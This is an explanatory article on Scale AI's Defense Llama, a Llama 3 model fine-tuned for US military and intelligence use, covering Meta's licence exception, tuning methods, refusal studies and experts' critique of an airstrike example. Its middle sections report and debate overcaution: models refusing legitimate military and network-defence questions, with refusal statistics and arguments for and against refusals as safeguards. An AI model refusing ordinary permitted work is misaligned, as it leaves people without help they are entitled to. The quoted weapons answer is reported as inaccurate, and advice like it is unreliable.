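# Defense Llama: Scale AI's Language Model for US National Security

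## What Defense Llama is, the licence exception behind it, and what became of it

Defense Llama is a language model for US military and intelligence staff. The San Francisco company Scale AI made it by further training Meta's Llama 3 on military material, and announced it on 4 November 2024. On the same day, Meta said it was opening its Llama models to US national-security agencies and their contractors, a use that the models' licence terms forbade. Scale offers Defense Llama only to government customers, through its Donovan software platform. It has published no model size, training set or test scores, so most of what outsiders know comes from the company's own statements and one demonstration to a reporter.

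### Models, weights and fine-tuning

A large language model is a program that learns from a great deal of text to predict the next word. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* page for Llama explains that the model generates text by repeating this prediction, one word after another. It answers questions and drafts reports in the same way. The model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how it responds. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers and alter it.

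Meta lets people download Llama's weights, which makes Llama an open-weight model, though Meta prefers the term "open source". Fortune (2024) reported that many people in the traditional open-source software community reject that label because Meta does not disclose Llama's training data and its licence restricts how people may use the models. In its FAQ, Meta answers the question of whether Llama is open source by referring to "a bespoke commercial license".

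Llama appeals to military customers because they can run it in isolation. Joel Kaplan, as Meta's chief global affairs officer, argued in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* that a government can install Llama on its own secure machines without passing sensitive data through an outside AI provider, and can train it further on its own secret data.

That further training is called fine-tuning. A developer trains a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which changes its weights and so changes what it knows or how it answers. Scale did this to Llama 3 and has not released the resulting weights. Anyone can download and test Llama 3, but The Intercept (2024) confirmed that Defense Llama is not available to the public, so outside researchers can only guess at how Scale's tuning changed the model.

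### Scale AI and Donovan

Alexandr Wang and Lucy Guo founded Scale in 2016. Its first business was data labelling, in which people mark up images and text to train AI models. The company has held contracts with the US Air Force and Army since 2020. In May 2023, it unveiled Donovan and announced a deployment to the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which it described as the first deployment of a large language model on a classified network, according to the press release in Defence Industries' *Scale Ai Partners With Xviii Airborne Corps For First Llm Deployment* (2023).

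Donovan is the software through which users work with a model. A user uploads documents or connects a database, picks a model, and asks questions or builds "agents", programs that use the model to carry out multi-step jobs. Scale AI advertises a choice of models from different makers and a screen for comparing their answers on its product page, *Donovan*. In *Scale Public Sector* (2025), a review of 2024, the company reported government authorisations for Donovan's use with sensitive unclassified data, and support for the military's secret and top-secret networks.

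### The announcement of 4 November 2024

The launch post, Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024), gives two main uses: planning military or intelligence operations, and understanding an adversary's vulnerabilities. In its one worked example, a military planner wants to know how an enemy would attack a US base, explores ways to counter the attack, and writes contingency plans. Scale also promised answers in the house style of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The post credits the model to a collaboration among Meta, Scale and unnamed "defense experts", and includes a supportive quotation from David Wehner, Meta's chief strategy officer.

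The post's statements about availability are a little hard to reconcile. It describes Defense Llama as available "exclusively in controlled U.S. government environments within Scale Donovan", but a few paragraphs later as ready for integration into command-and-control platforms, intelligence analysis tools and decision-support systems. This probably means that customers can connect Donovan to those other systems, an option the Donovan page also offers. Scale did not name any system that had been connected this way.

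Dan Tadross, then Scale's head of federal delivery and a Marine Corps reservist, showed the model to a reporter that day. He said there were "already some users from combatant commands and other military groups" on certain networks, according to DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users*. (Combatant commands are the joint headquarters that run US operations in a region or in a field such as cyber warfare.) Tadross would not confirm which classified networks carried the model or which units had it. DefenseScoop reported both experimental and operational uses but quoted no users and described no completed tasks.

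Other reporting from that month adds little. The Intercept asked Scale whether Defense Department customers were using the model for questions about bombing a building, as its advertisement showed, and got no answer. Hays (2024), in *The new ‘land grab’ for AI companies, from Meta to OpenAI*, cited several people with knowledge of the matter who said that agencies from the Air Force to intelligence groups were testing tools from Meta, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Scale and others. Much of this work appeared to be small projects and tests, and Hays did not mention Defense Llama by name. Defense Llama plausibly had some early users, but the claim rests on the word of the company selling it, and there is no public figure for how many there were.

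### The licence and the exception

Llama's weights are free to download, but users must accept conditions, including an acceptable use policy, which Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) defines as a developer's policy on how others can and cannot use its model. Under Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy*, users agree that they "will not use, or allow others to use" the model for a list of purposes. The second group on that list covers activities that carry a risk of death or injury, and its first entry reads "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", followed by anything subject to the US export rules for arms. That entry covers a tool for planning military and intelligence operations. The words "or allow others to use" would also cover a company that tuned the model and sold access to an army, even if the company planned no operations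 itself.

Meta lifted this bar for some users on 4 November 2024. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that the company was making Llama available to US government agencies, including those working on defence, and to private companies supporting them. He listed fourteen partners, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir, Anduril and Scale, and wrote that Scale "is fine-tuning Llama to support specific national security team missions".

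Clegg's post never mentions the acceptable use policy. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors* (2024) and a Deccan Herald report called the move an exception to it. In the longer version of the Bloomberg story on NDTV, a Meta spokesperson confirmed that similar agencies and contractors in the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which form the Five Eyes intelligence partnership with the United States, would also get access. According to the same story, Meta would have no say in how US agencies or its partners used the technology. The spokesperson said governments were responsible for ensuring its use was lawful and ethical.

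Meta did not add the exception to its written policy. In August 2026, the copy of the Llama 3 policy on its developer site still banned military, warfare and espionage uses, with no exemption for any government. Meta released Llama 4 in 2025, after announcing the exception, and the copy of the Llama 4 policy in ScanCode LicenseDB, a public collection of software licences, repeats the ban.

The two are compatible because Meta can grant permission separately from the licence and policy. In its FAQ, Meta invites researchers, government agencies, "government partner" organisations and others to send a detailed request if the licence or policy prohibits their intended use, and says it will consider such requests case by case. The general rule therefore still applies to everyone who downloads Llama unless Meta grants an exception. Neither Clegg's post nor the FAQ sets out what a permitted military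 user must agree to in return, so outsiders cannot tell, for instance, whether the policy's separate ban on using Llama to operate critical infrastructure still applies to an army that has Meta's permission.

In a September 2025 post, Kaplan announced that Meta was extending Llama access to France, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea, and to NATO and European Union institutions. He said Meta would consider further countries in consultation with the US government. Meta again listed Scale among the partners that would bring Llama-based products to these customers. As an example of military work in progress, Kaplan cited an Army pilot project to speed up routine repairs. The post does not mention Defense Llama.

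### When did the tuning begin?

DefenseScoop wrote that Scale had tuned the model "over the last year" from Llama 3. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, less than seven months before Scale announced Defense Llama, so Scale cannot have spent a full year on that model. Even so, the tuning must have started before Meta announced its exception, because Scale could not have trained the model, installed it on classified networks and signed up users from the combatant commands in a day. The Intercept wrote that Scale used Llama 3.0 "following the policy change", which fits the order of the announcements better than the order of the work.

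"The last year" may loosely mean "during 2024", or it may include earlier work. Tadross told DefenseScoop that Defense Llama grew in some ways out of Scale's testing and experiments with combatant commands and with the Marine Corps University's School of Advanced Warfighting, where staff had found that existing models answered some military questions badly. If Scale began by tuning an older Llama, the same licence problem would have arisen earlier, because Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* has the same ban on military use.

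No public record shows that Meta gave Scale permission before November, but the circumstantial case for a private arrangement is fairly good. Scale describes the model as a joint effort with Meta, a senior Meta executive endorsed it on launch day, and Meta was already an investor in Scale. Clegg's post also describes some partners' projects as well under way, saying, for example, that Lockheed Martin "has incorporated" Llama into its AI development system. It would be odd for Meta to celebrate work that it regarded as a breach of its licence. But Meta declined to comment to The Intercept, and neither company has published a date on which permission began. The public evidence is equally consistent with an informal understanding, a written waiver and a breach that Meta chose to overlook.

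### The product after 2024

In January 2025 Scale AI listed Defense Llama among its highlights of the previous year, but it then began to use the name less. A later product page, *Fine-Tuned LLMs for Defense*, has much the same content, including the example of the attack on a US base, but uses the terms "custom LLMs for defense" and "Defense LLM". The models are still built on Llama 3 and available only through Donovan. Scale has not explained the change of wording, though the plural "LLMs" suggests a shift from selling one finished model to selling a tuning service.

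In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale for more than $14 billion, in shares without voting rights, and Wang left to take a senior post at Meta. Jason Droege replaced him as chief executive, and Francis deSouza succeeded Droege in July 2026. Meta, which supplied the base model and decides who may put it to military use, thus owns nearly half of the company that sells the tuned version.

Scale's Pentagon business grew a great deal in this period. In September 2025 it signed a five-year agreement with the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, with a ceiling of $100 million. Harris (2025), writing for the company in *From Prototype to Production*, described it as a way for any part of the department to buy Scale's platforms, on networks up to top secret. The first project was a $40.7 million commitment to prepare data for use with AI, according to Axios' *Scale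 AI strikes deal with Pentagon* (2025). In May 2026 the department raised the ceiling to $500 million. Tadross, by then head of Scale's public-sector business, said in Bloomberg Law's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) that the Pentagon had been "pushing the limits" of the original contract. The ceiling is the most the department may spend under the agreement, and actual spending may be far lower.

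None of the published accounts of these agreements connects them to Defense Llama. Harris (2026), in *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million*, lists what the money can buy: the company's data-labelling system, a platform on which government staff tune and test their own models, Donovan, and short engineering projects. Washington Technology's *DOD grows Scale AI agreement to $500M* (2026) gives much the same list. Scale told Axios that, unlike other AI companies, which were offering the department their own language models, it was selling the whole chain of services. Since the agreement covers Donovan, and Donovan includes Defense Llama, a military unit could presumably get the model this way. There is no evidence that one has, and the $500 million figure is not a measure of demand for the model.

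The model remains on sale, or did until very recently. In April 2026 Carahsoft, a reseller to government, still listed a Defense Llama datasheet. Scale AI's *Donovan* page offered customers "pre-existing models like Defense Llama" in August 2026 and still did in October. That line is the latest public trace of the product, and it proves only that Scale had not taken the line down. The sample screens on the same page show ordinary versions of Llama, 3.1 and 3.3, both newer than the Llama 3.0 that The Intercept identified as Defense Llama's base.

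There are reasons to doubt that many people still use Defense Llama, a model from 2024. Hisham Mohamed wrote in *The Anatomy of AI Deployment*, published by Scale on 4 November 2026, exactly two years after the launch, that in government projects "models are swapped every few months". Military staff can also use other models through the Pentagon's general AI portal, which already had Google's Gemini when it added ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

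Scale has moved on to other base models. Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026), published on 1 December, describes tuning Nvidia's open Nemotron models. It also reports that Scale separately fine-tuned a small, unidentified open model to write intelligence reports for a customer in the Department of War, the current administration's name for the Defense Department. The small model beat systems built on the leading commercial models at under 1% of the cost, and it runs on portable hardware, so officers can use it when communications are cut off. Scale advertised Defense Llama for a similar job in 2024, but the post does not mention that model.

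## How it was tuned to answer military questions

Scale tuned Defense Llama largely so that it would answer military users' questions instead of refusing them. Developers train commercial chatbots to decline questions about subjects like warfare, drug use and human trafficking. Tadross told DefenseScoop that for the general public these protections "make all the sense in the world". But the models declined some questions about war planning even on classified networks, where only trained and approved officials could use them. He said an officer in an exercise might "slam the laptop closed" after getting the reply "You should seek a diplomatic solution".

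Running the model on a secure network does not stop it from refusing military questions, because much of that behaviour is in the weights. Some refusals come from separate filters that block questions or answers, which an operator can set differently for each installation. Others come from the model's training and remain wherever it is installed, so Scale had to train the model further.

### The Iran demonstration

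Tadross put the same questions to Defense Llama and another company's model, side by side in Donovan. One was about choosing a munition, and another was about the tactics Iran had used against coalition forces. The other company's model gave what he called "a straight refusal". Defense Llama wrote several paragraphs on Iran's use of ballistic missiles, cyber warfare, intelligence gathering, terrorist groups and naval forces, which he judged to be "very much in line with what they've actually done".

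The refusal looks unhelpful, since newspapers have covered the events in the question for years. But the demonstration is weak evidence of how much the tuning achieved, because Scale chose the questions, and DefenseScoop did not name the other model or report what filters and instructions it ran under. A comparison with ordinary Llama 3 would have been more useful, because Llama 3 might have answered the Iran question too. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics, and a small version of Llama 3 declined only six of them.

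### Supervised fine-tuning

Scale used two standard methods, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Supervised fine-tuning uses requests paired with good answers, and adjusts the model's weights to make each next word of the answer more probable. After many examples, the model tends to answer new requests in a similar way.

Scale AI's dataset, which the company described as "vast", included military doctrine (the armed forces' official guidance on how to operate), international humanitarian law, and policies intended to match the Pentagon's rules for armed conflict and its ethical principles for AI. Manuals and treaties are not written as questions and answers, so someone has to turn them into examples. Scale says only that its experts generated data.

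Park, In and colleagues (2026) published a full account of how to do this in *SALUTE*, a project by two Korean universities and the defence company Hanwha Systems. They started with 8,119 public US military documents and ten years of official defence news. For each passage they selected, an AI system chose a suitable kind of task, such as explaining a concept or the purpose of an exercise, then wrote questions and answered them from the passage and related texts. This produced 255,000 question-and-answer pairs. Before training its model on these pairs, the team trained it on the raw documents, a step that Scale does not mention.

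On the team's own multiple-choice test, the untuned model scored 72.0% and the tuned model scored 86.0% after all the training. GPT-5, a much stronger general model, scored 92.2%, though it had helped select the questions, which may have favoured it. Tuning can evidently teach a small model a good deal about military matters, but a strong general model may still know more.

A model can also know the rules but apply them badly. Johns and colleagues found that models picked out facts, such as signs of hostile intent, more reliably than they weighed competing values or judged proportionality, the rule that expected civilian harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. That Scale trained Defense Llama on humanitarian law is therefore weak evidence that the model applies that law correctly.

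### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Tone is hard to teach with example answers alone, because people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback makes use of such choices. A person compares two answers to the same question and marks the better one, which gives a preference pair. From many pairs, the developer trains a scoring program that assigns each answer a number. A standard formula connects the scores to the choices:

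Chance that a person prefers A to B = sigmoid(score of A − score of B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Suppose someone asks whether a storm will delay a ferry. Answer A is "The storm is likely to delay the ferry", and answer B is "Yikes, that boat is going nowhere!" If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula uses the difference of 1 to give a 73% chance that a person prefers A. Equal scores would give 50%, and a difference of 3 would give about 95%. If the person picks A, the training widens the gap between the scores a little. If the person picks B, the training narrows the gap by more, because the formula gave that choice only a 27% chance. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

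Tadross described a slightly different process to DefenseScoop, in which the model gives a response and then "you provide the type of response that you would have ...". The reviewer's version could form a preference pair with the model's original, but it could equally serve as an example for supervised fine-tuning, so it is hard to tell from this description how much reinforcement learning Scale did.

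Park and colleagues built about 19,000 pairs of answers in a comparable way. For each pair, they took a good answer and had another model write a fluent but flawed one, which might be incomplete, too general or subtly confused. They then trained the language model on the pairs using direct preference optimisation, which doesn't need a separate scoring program. Scale links human feedback to tone and has not said which of its two methods did more to reduce refusals.

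### Writing like an intelligence analyst

Tadross said his team built many examples from style guides that the intelligence agencies had already written. Scale AI attributes the guidelines to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), but does not name the document.

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a public document, gives an idea of the style. It assigns a fixed probability range to each word analysts use for likelihood. "Unlikely" means 20–45%, "likely" means 55–80% and "very likely" means 80–95%. Analysts must also put their main message first, and must not state their confidence in a judgement in the same sentence as the likelihood of an event.

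A model can learn to write "likely" in the right places without the forecasts it labels that way coming true 55% to 80% of the time. Tadross objected to an informal, social-media tone because "it doesn't instill a lot of confidence" in the answer. A professional tone presumably instills more confidence whether or not the answer is accurate, so it is more important to test the model's accuracy separately from its style.

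### What Scale has not published

Scale AI says it tested its defence models on its own "Department of Defense-specific evaluation benchmarks" to check their knowledge and their grasp of government terminology. It gives no sample questions or scores.

Scale does not give the model's size, which matters because Meta first released Llama 3 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, and the larger is considerably more capable. Scale also does not say how many training examples it used, who its experts were or how much of the data covered each subject. The datasheet that Carahsoft lists may contain more detail for customers.

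There is also no public refusal rate for Defense Llama, before or after tuning. Tadross said that Scale needed "to minimize those refusals", which leaves open how many remain and on what subjects.

### How often other models refuse

The most relevant public measurements come from FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*. They tested 31 public models and three military models made by their employer, EdgeRunner AI. US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 questions without AI help. The questions had to be realistic, common and likely to trigger a refusal.

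A program searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't". If it found one, another model judged whether the reply was a refusal, a deflection (a vague answer or a change of subject) or an admission that the model lacked the information. The researchers counted blank replies separately, because these probably came from outside filters. The table gives some results as percentages of replies.

| Model | Type | Answered | Refused | Deflected, blank or lacked information |
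|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Public | 66.7 | 25.8 | 7.6 |
| EdgeRunner Medium | Military | 63.7 | 33.8 | 2.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Public | 54.3 | 42.7 | 3.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Public | 46.6 | 33.5 | 19.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Public | 43.9 | 52.5 | 3.6 |
| EdgeRunner 20B | Military | 3.0 | 96.7 | 0.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Public | 3.0 | 97.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT 5 Nano | Public | 1.5 | 97.3 | 1.3 |

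DeepSeek R1 had the highest answer rate of the public models, and GPT 5 Nano had the lowest. The researchers did not test Defense Llama or any version of Llama 3. The answer rates of the two Llama 4 models differ by about ten percentage points, so neither is a good guide to how often Llama 3 would answer.

EdgeRunner 20B, a version of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b tuned for military work, refused questions at almost the same rate as the original, so military tuning alone does not necessarily end refusals. EdgeRunner Medium, which the same company tuned from Mistral Small 3.2, answered far more often, but the paper gives no figure for the untuned Mistral model, which may already have answered most of the questions. Scale says it set out to reduce refusals in Defense Llama, and the demonstration suggests it had some success, but these results are not enough to work out the model's refusal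 rate.

The percentages also depend heavily on the choice of questions. GPT 5 Mini refused 94.7% of the time in the veterans' test, but Johns and colleagues recorded no refusals from it on their 519 questions. DeepSeek R1 refused 25.8% of the time in the veterans' test and 1.3% in the other. Johns and colleagues used multiple-choice questions that they had checked to avoid violent content, while the veterans looked for questions that models were likely to refuse. The refusal rate for a headquarters' everyday questions probably lies between the two and would vary with the job.

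The results also call for caution because EdgeRunner AI sells military models, so it benefits from evidence that ordinary ones do not work for soldiers, and it keeps the 221 questions private. The test does not check whether answers are right, and it may miss some evasions because the judging model examines only replies that contain one of the listed phrases. A reply that recommended diplomacy without using any of those phrases would probably count as an answer.

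### Are refusals a defect or a safeguard?

FitzGerald and colleagues argue that military action is inherently violent, and that soldiers often need to understand terrorist tactics to defend against them. They believe a model must not refuse a soldier's legitimate question. Johns and colleagues add that even rare refusals can matter, because they tend to concentrate on serious subjects such as the treatment of detainees or the authority to use force. The person who asked must then work without the help the system was supposed to give.

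There is good evidence that models often refuse legitimate requests because of the words they contain. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised competition in which people defended computer networks. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, all of which were legitimate. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", but only 11.2% of requests with the same meaning that lacked such words. Johns and colleagues found that ordinary military terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent" also seemed to trigger refusals. Refusals based on vocabulary obstruct honest users, and dishonest users can avoid them by rewording their requests.

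The argument for keeping refusals is that an authorised user can still be mistaken, in a hurry or acting illegally, and a refusal may at least make them stop and think. OpenAI took a similar position when it agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), it said that it would keep control of its safety systems and would not supply "guardrails off" models. It ruled out the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons and for high-stakes automated decisions. It also said that it remained unwilling to remove key safeguards to improve performance on national-security work.

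These positions are closer than they sound. FitzGerald and colleagues want military models to keep many safety behaviours and lose only those that prevent soldiers from carrying out a mission. Johns and colleagues call for "calibrated refusals", which would separate lawful requests from prohibited ones, and for a separate program that checks answers against military rules and passes doubtful cases to a person. The main difficulty is that a model may not be able to tell the two kinds of request apart, because it works mainly from the text it is given, and a lawful question about a target can have the same wording as an unlawful one. This is a reason to rely on commanders, lawyers and records of use as well as on the model.

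The three published tests cannot show whether Scale struck a sensible balance, because they use only legitimate requests. They measure how often a model wrongly refuses, but not how often it rightly refuses an unlawful order, so a model that never refused anything would get a perfect score on all of them. Outsiders would need both figures for Defense Llama to judge the balance, and Scale has published neither.

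### The Pentagon's request for "minimal refusal rates"

By 2026, contract documents addressed the complaint Tadross had described. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported that a version of OpenAI's prototype contract with the Pentagon, worth up to $200 million over two years, called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept had obtained the document through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit.

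OpenAI denied ever accepting this wording. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the document appeared to be an earlier draft from the department, and that OpenAI had rejected the clause and the department had agreed to remove it. But The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the released documents was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the outlet to disregard that confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

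Another document, which both sides signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded contract with the same version number. This is evidence that the clause was in force, but not proof, since the parties could have changed the text before signing. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, two of the released documents contain a request to minimise refusals, and both the Pentagon and OpenAI say these were drafts released by mistake. The Intercept discloses in the report that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

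The Pentagon almost certainly made the request, since OpenAI itself says the Pentagon proposed the wording. It is still unclear whether OpenAI signed it. The clause would not necessarily contradict the company's public promises, since a model could answer nearly all lawful requests and still refuse the uses OpenAI has ruled out. The government blacked out much of the document before releasing it, and the published wording does not show how few refusals would count as "minimal" or which requests the Pentagon expected the model to accept.

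## The airstrike example and the experts' objections

Scale put an invented exchange about bombing a building on Defense Llama's web page as an example. On 24 November 2024, The Intercept published the reactions of munitions and targeting experts, who called the answer useless and wrong in places.

The user in the image asks which JDAMs an F-35B fighter could use to destroy a reinforced concrete building "while minimizing collateral damage". A JDAM is a kit that turns an unguided bomb into a guided one, and collateral damage is unintended harm to civilians or their property. The reply suggests three guided bombs, weighing from 500 to 2,000 pounds. In the excerpt quoted in Keegan's *Military chatbot powered by Meta AI*, it calls the heaviest "an excellent choice for destroying reinforced concrete buildings". The military calls this kind of task weaponeering, which means choosing a weapon and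 how to use it to achieve a desired effect on a given target.

### What the munitions experts objected to

Trevor Ball, a former bomb disposal technician in the US Army, found factual errors in the answer. It gave the wrong version number for the warhead it described, and it included a 500-pound bomb for penetrating hard targets, which the US does not have in its arsenal. Keegan's quotation includes the version number, so Ball's account is not the only evidence of that error. Mistakes like these are serious in a weapons adviser but probably the easiest to fix, since a model can look up designations if it has a correct catalogue.

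Ball also objected to the question because, by asking for a JDAM and for the building's destruction, the user had already ruled out the weapons that forces generally use to limit harm to civilians. N.R. Jenzen-Jones, director of the consultancy Armament Research Services, asked why the aircraft had to be an F-35 and the weapon a JDAM. The reply in the image includes none of these objections. Scale had tuned the model to refuse less often, but a good adviser would have asked the user what the strike was meant to achieve instead of refusing or simply answering.

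The user also says only that the building is made of reinforced concrete, not where it is, what it is for or who is nearby. Those facts largely determine how many civilians a strike would endanger. Ball said advice on destroying the building would be "worthless" without more information.

The experts were unsure who would ask such a question, because people who do weaponeering already know the basics. Jenzen-Jones thought the answer would be "much more dangerous" if the user were an analyst without munitions training. Such a person would be less likely to notice the technical errors, and the answer would reinforce the probably false belief that the weapon had to be a JDAM.

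This worry is relevant to how Scale expected customers to use the model. Tadross told DefenseScoop that the model would reduce the number of headquarters staff doing the "grunt work" of pulling data together, so that fewer people could draw on more information and decide faster. He was not talking specifically about choosing bombs, but a smaller staff has fewer people who might spot a mistake. Cutting staff is therefore safe only if the model's answers are reliable or the remaining staff can check them.

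### How the military estimates collateral damage

Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force targeting officer who helped plan strikes against Islamic State, told The Intercept that the choice of munition is "one factor of many" in limiting civilian harm. He said a team of experts normally works towards the final decision. Public military documents support this description.

The fullest account of how the US military estimates collateral damage is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction that the military has since updated. Regional commands keep a list of places that forces should not strike, such as medical, religious and educational sites. For a proposed target, a trained analyst works through up to five levels of analysis. At each level, the analyst checks whether the weapon's effects could reach civilian buildings or other protected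 objects. If not, the estimate is "low" and the analysis can stop, provided the attack follows the conditions for that level. Otherwise the analyst moves to the next level, which uses more detail about the weapon, the target and the surroundings.

The fifth level estimates casualties. If the estimate exceeds a limit in the operation's rules of engagement, the target counts as sensitive and needs separate approval. Commanders use the estimate when they judge whether a strike is necessary and proportionate, but it does not by itself determine whether they attack.

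The five levels remain in the Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026). Analysts take a five-day course and must repeat it if they score below 80% on either the practical or the written exam. The course also introduces accredited software that automates the estimates, so the military does not object to automation itself. Scale has not announced any similar approval for Defense Llama.

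The official method also has weaknesses. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, it leaves out several things, including weapon malfunctions, secondary explosions, and passing people or cars. Defense Daily reported an argument for recalibrating the method in case it systematically overestimates or underestimates civilian casualties. AI might help with some of these gaps. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes software that detects civilians moving near a target, whom planners might otherwise miss, and lets a trained officer confirm or reject each detection. This task is much narrower than recommending a bomb, and the officer can check the result against the evidence.

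### The legal objection

Jessica Dorsey, who studies automated warfare at Utrecht University School of Law, told The Intercept that consulting Defense Llama in this way seemed to bypass planners' legal obligations. She called the approach in the example "almost amateurish" and pointed out that using a guided bomb does not in itself reduce civilian harm.

The law of war requires attackers to take precautions. As Just Security explains, they must do everything feasible to verify that a target is lawful, and must consider whether a different target, tactic or weapon would achieve the same purpose with less harm. The exchange on Scale's website covers only the choice of weapon, and only among JDAMs.

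Dorsey's objection is strong against a planner who acts on such an answer without further checks, but weaker against one who uses it as a first idea and then completes the normal process, because the attackers would still have taken the required precautions. The image does not show what the user does next. A responsible advertisement could have shown the model referring the user to a collateral damage analyst, or at least prompting the user for details of what was near the building.

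### Scale's reply and the live demonstration

Scale's spokesperson, Heather Horniak, said the image was meant only to show that a model customised for defence "can respond to military-focused questions", not to represent what Defense Llama can do. She called it "ridiculous" to claim that a hypothetical website example represents the output of a deployed model that Scale has tuned on relevant material for its user. After The Intercept asked for comment, Scale added a small caption, "for demo purposes only", under the image.

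This is a reasonable defence of the model. Companies often use mock-ups in advertisements, and a real user might have given the model target data and weapons manuals that Scale could not put on a public website. Horniak's statement also leaves open whether the model wrote the answer. If marketing staff wrote it, its errors are not evidence of how Defense Llama performs.

It is a poor defence of the advertisement. Scale promised "accurate, meaningful, and relevant responses", then illustrated the promise with an answer that was inaccurate and, according to the experts, of little use. Whether a person or a model wrote the text, Scale evidently did not have a competent munitions specialist check it, or ignored the specialist's advice, even though it credited "defense experts" with helping to build the product. Scale added the caption only after a reporter asked about the image.

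The demonstration to DefenseScoop on launch day gives a somewhat better impression. The Intercept described it as the "same" scenario, but the wording differed. The user, "a military planner", asked which munition to select against a hardened structure while limiting damage to a nearby civilian facility. This version did not specify an aircraft or a JDAM, so the answer could include other weapons, and it mentioned the civilian building that made the choice difficult.

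Defense Llama's long answer listed factors to consider, including the hardness of the target, its distance from civilian facilities, the environment and the time available. The competing model returned an apology, with a note that the question was outside its scope and a suggestion to look elsewhere. Defense Llama's list covers some of the information that Ball and Jenzen-Jones found missing from the website example, which suggests that the real model could do better than the advertisement.

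But DefenseScoop did not publish the full answer or say which munition, if any, the model recommended, and it did not ask a munitions expert to assess the answer. Naming the right factors is also easier than weighing them correctly for a particular target. One advertisement and one demonstration are too few to show how often Defense Llama gives bad weapons advice. To measure that, specialists would have to grade its answers to many realistic questions, including some with false premises.

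### Language models in targeting since 2024

Bryant told The Intercept in 2024 that no US targeting cell was using a model "such as this" to choose weapons or limit collateral damage, and that anyone who proposed doing so would be "promptly laughed out of the room". The same month, the data company Palantir announced that it would bring Anthropic's language model Claude to classified networks. Within sixteen months, US forces were using language models in the software that helped them select targets in Iran.

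That software is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines data from drones, satellites and other sources on a single map. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which began on 28 February 2026. Most of the AI that spots possible targets in images is computer vision, an older technology. The language models let staff question the data in ordinary English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and develop possible courses of action. A separate algorithm ranks the forces available for a strike. CSIS based part of this account on Palantir's demonstrations, at least one of which showed planned features.

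The closest match to Scale's advertisement is a statement made in March by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports him saying that Maven generated courses of action that covered the munitions to use. It is not clear whether a language model, another algorithm or a person chose those munitions, and these accounts do not report that a language model estimated collateral damage. Bryant's narrow claim may therefore still hold, although few people would now laugh at the idea.

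Officials' statements conflict on which models the military used. CSIS says Claude powered Maven's language functions. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, used Claude for tasks including "target identification". But Stanley told a court that Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, helped deploy "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets" in the first four days, according to Air Force Times. According to Oman Observer's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* (2026), he testified under oath that Project Maven, the wider programme behind the software, was using Grok.

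Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has said that the department relied on a single model before the dispute with Anthropic. Grok may have had a minor role, or been used in another part of Project Maven. Stanley also had a reason to emphasise Grok's importance, because the government was seeking dismissal of a lawsuit against a power plant that supplies xAI's data centres.

By September, the Pentagon had moved Maven from Claude to other models after its break with Anthropic. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Michael told reporters Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok "way faster" than both. Michael did not say which model gave the most accurate answers. None of these accounts mentions Defense Llama.

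### Speed and human judgement

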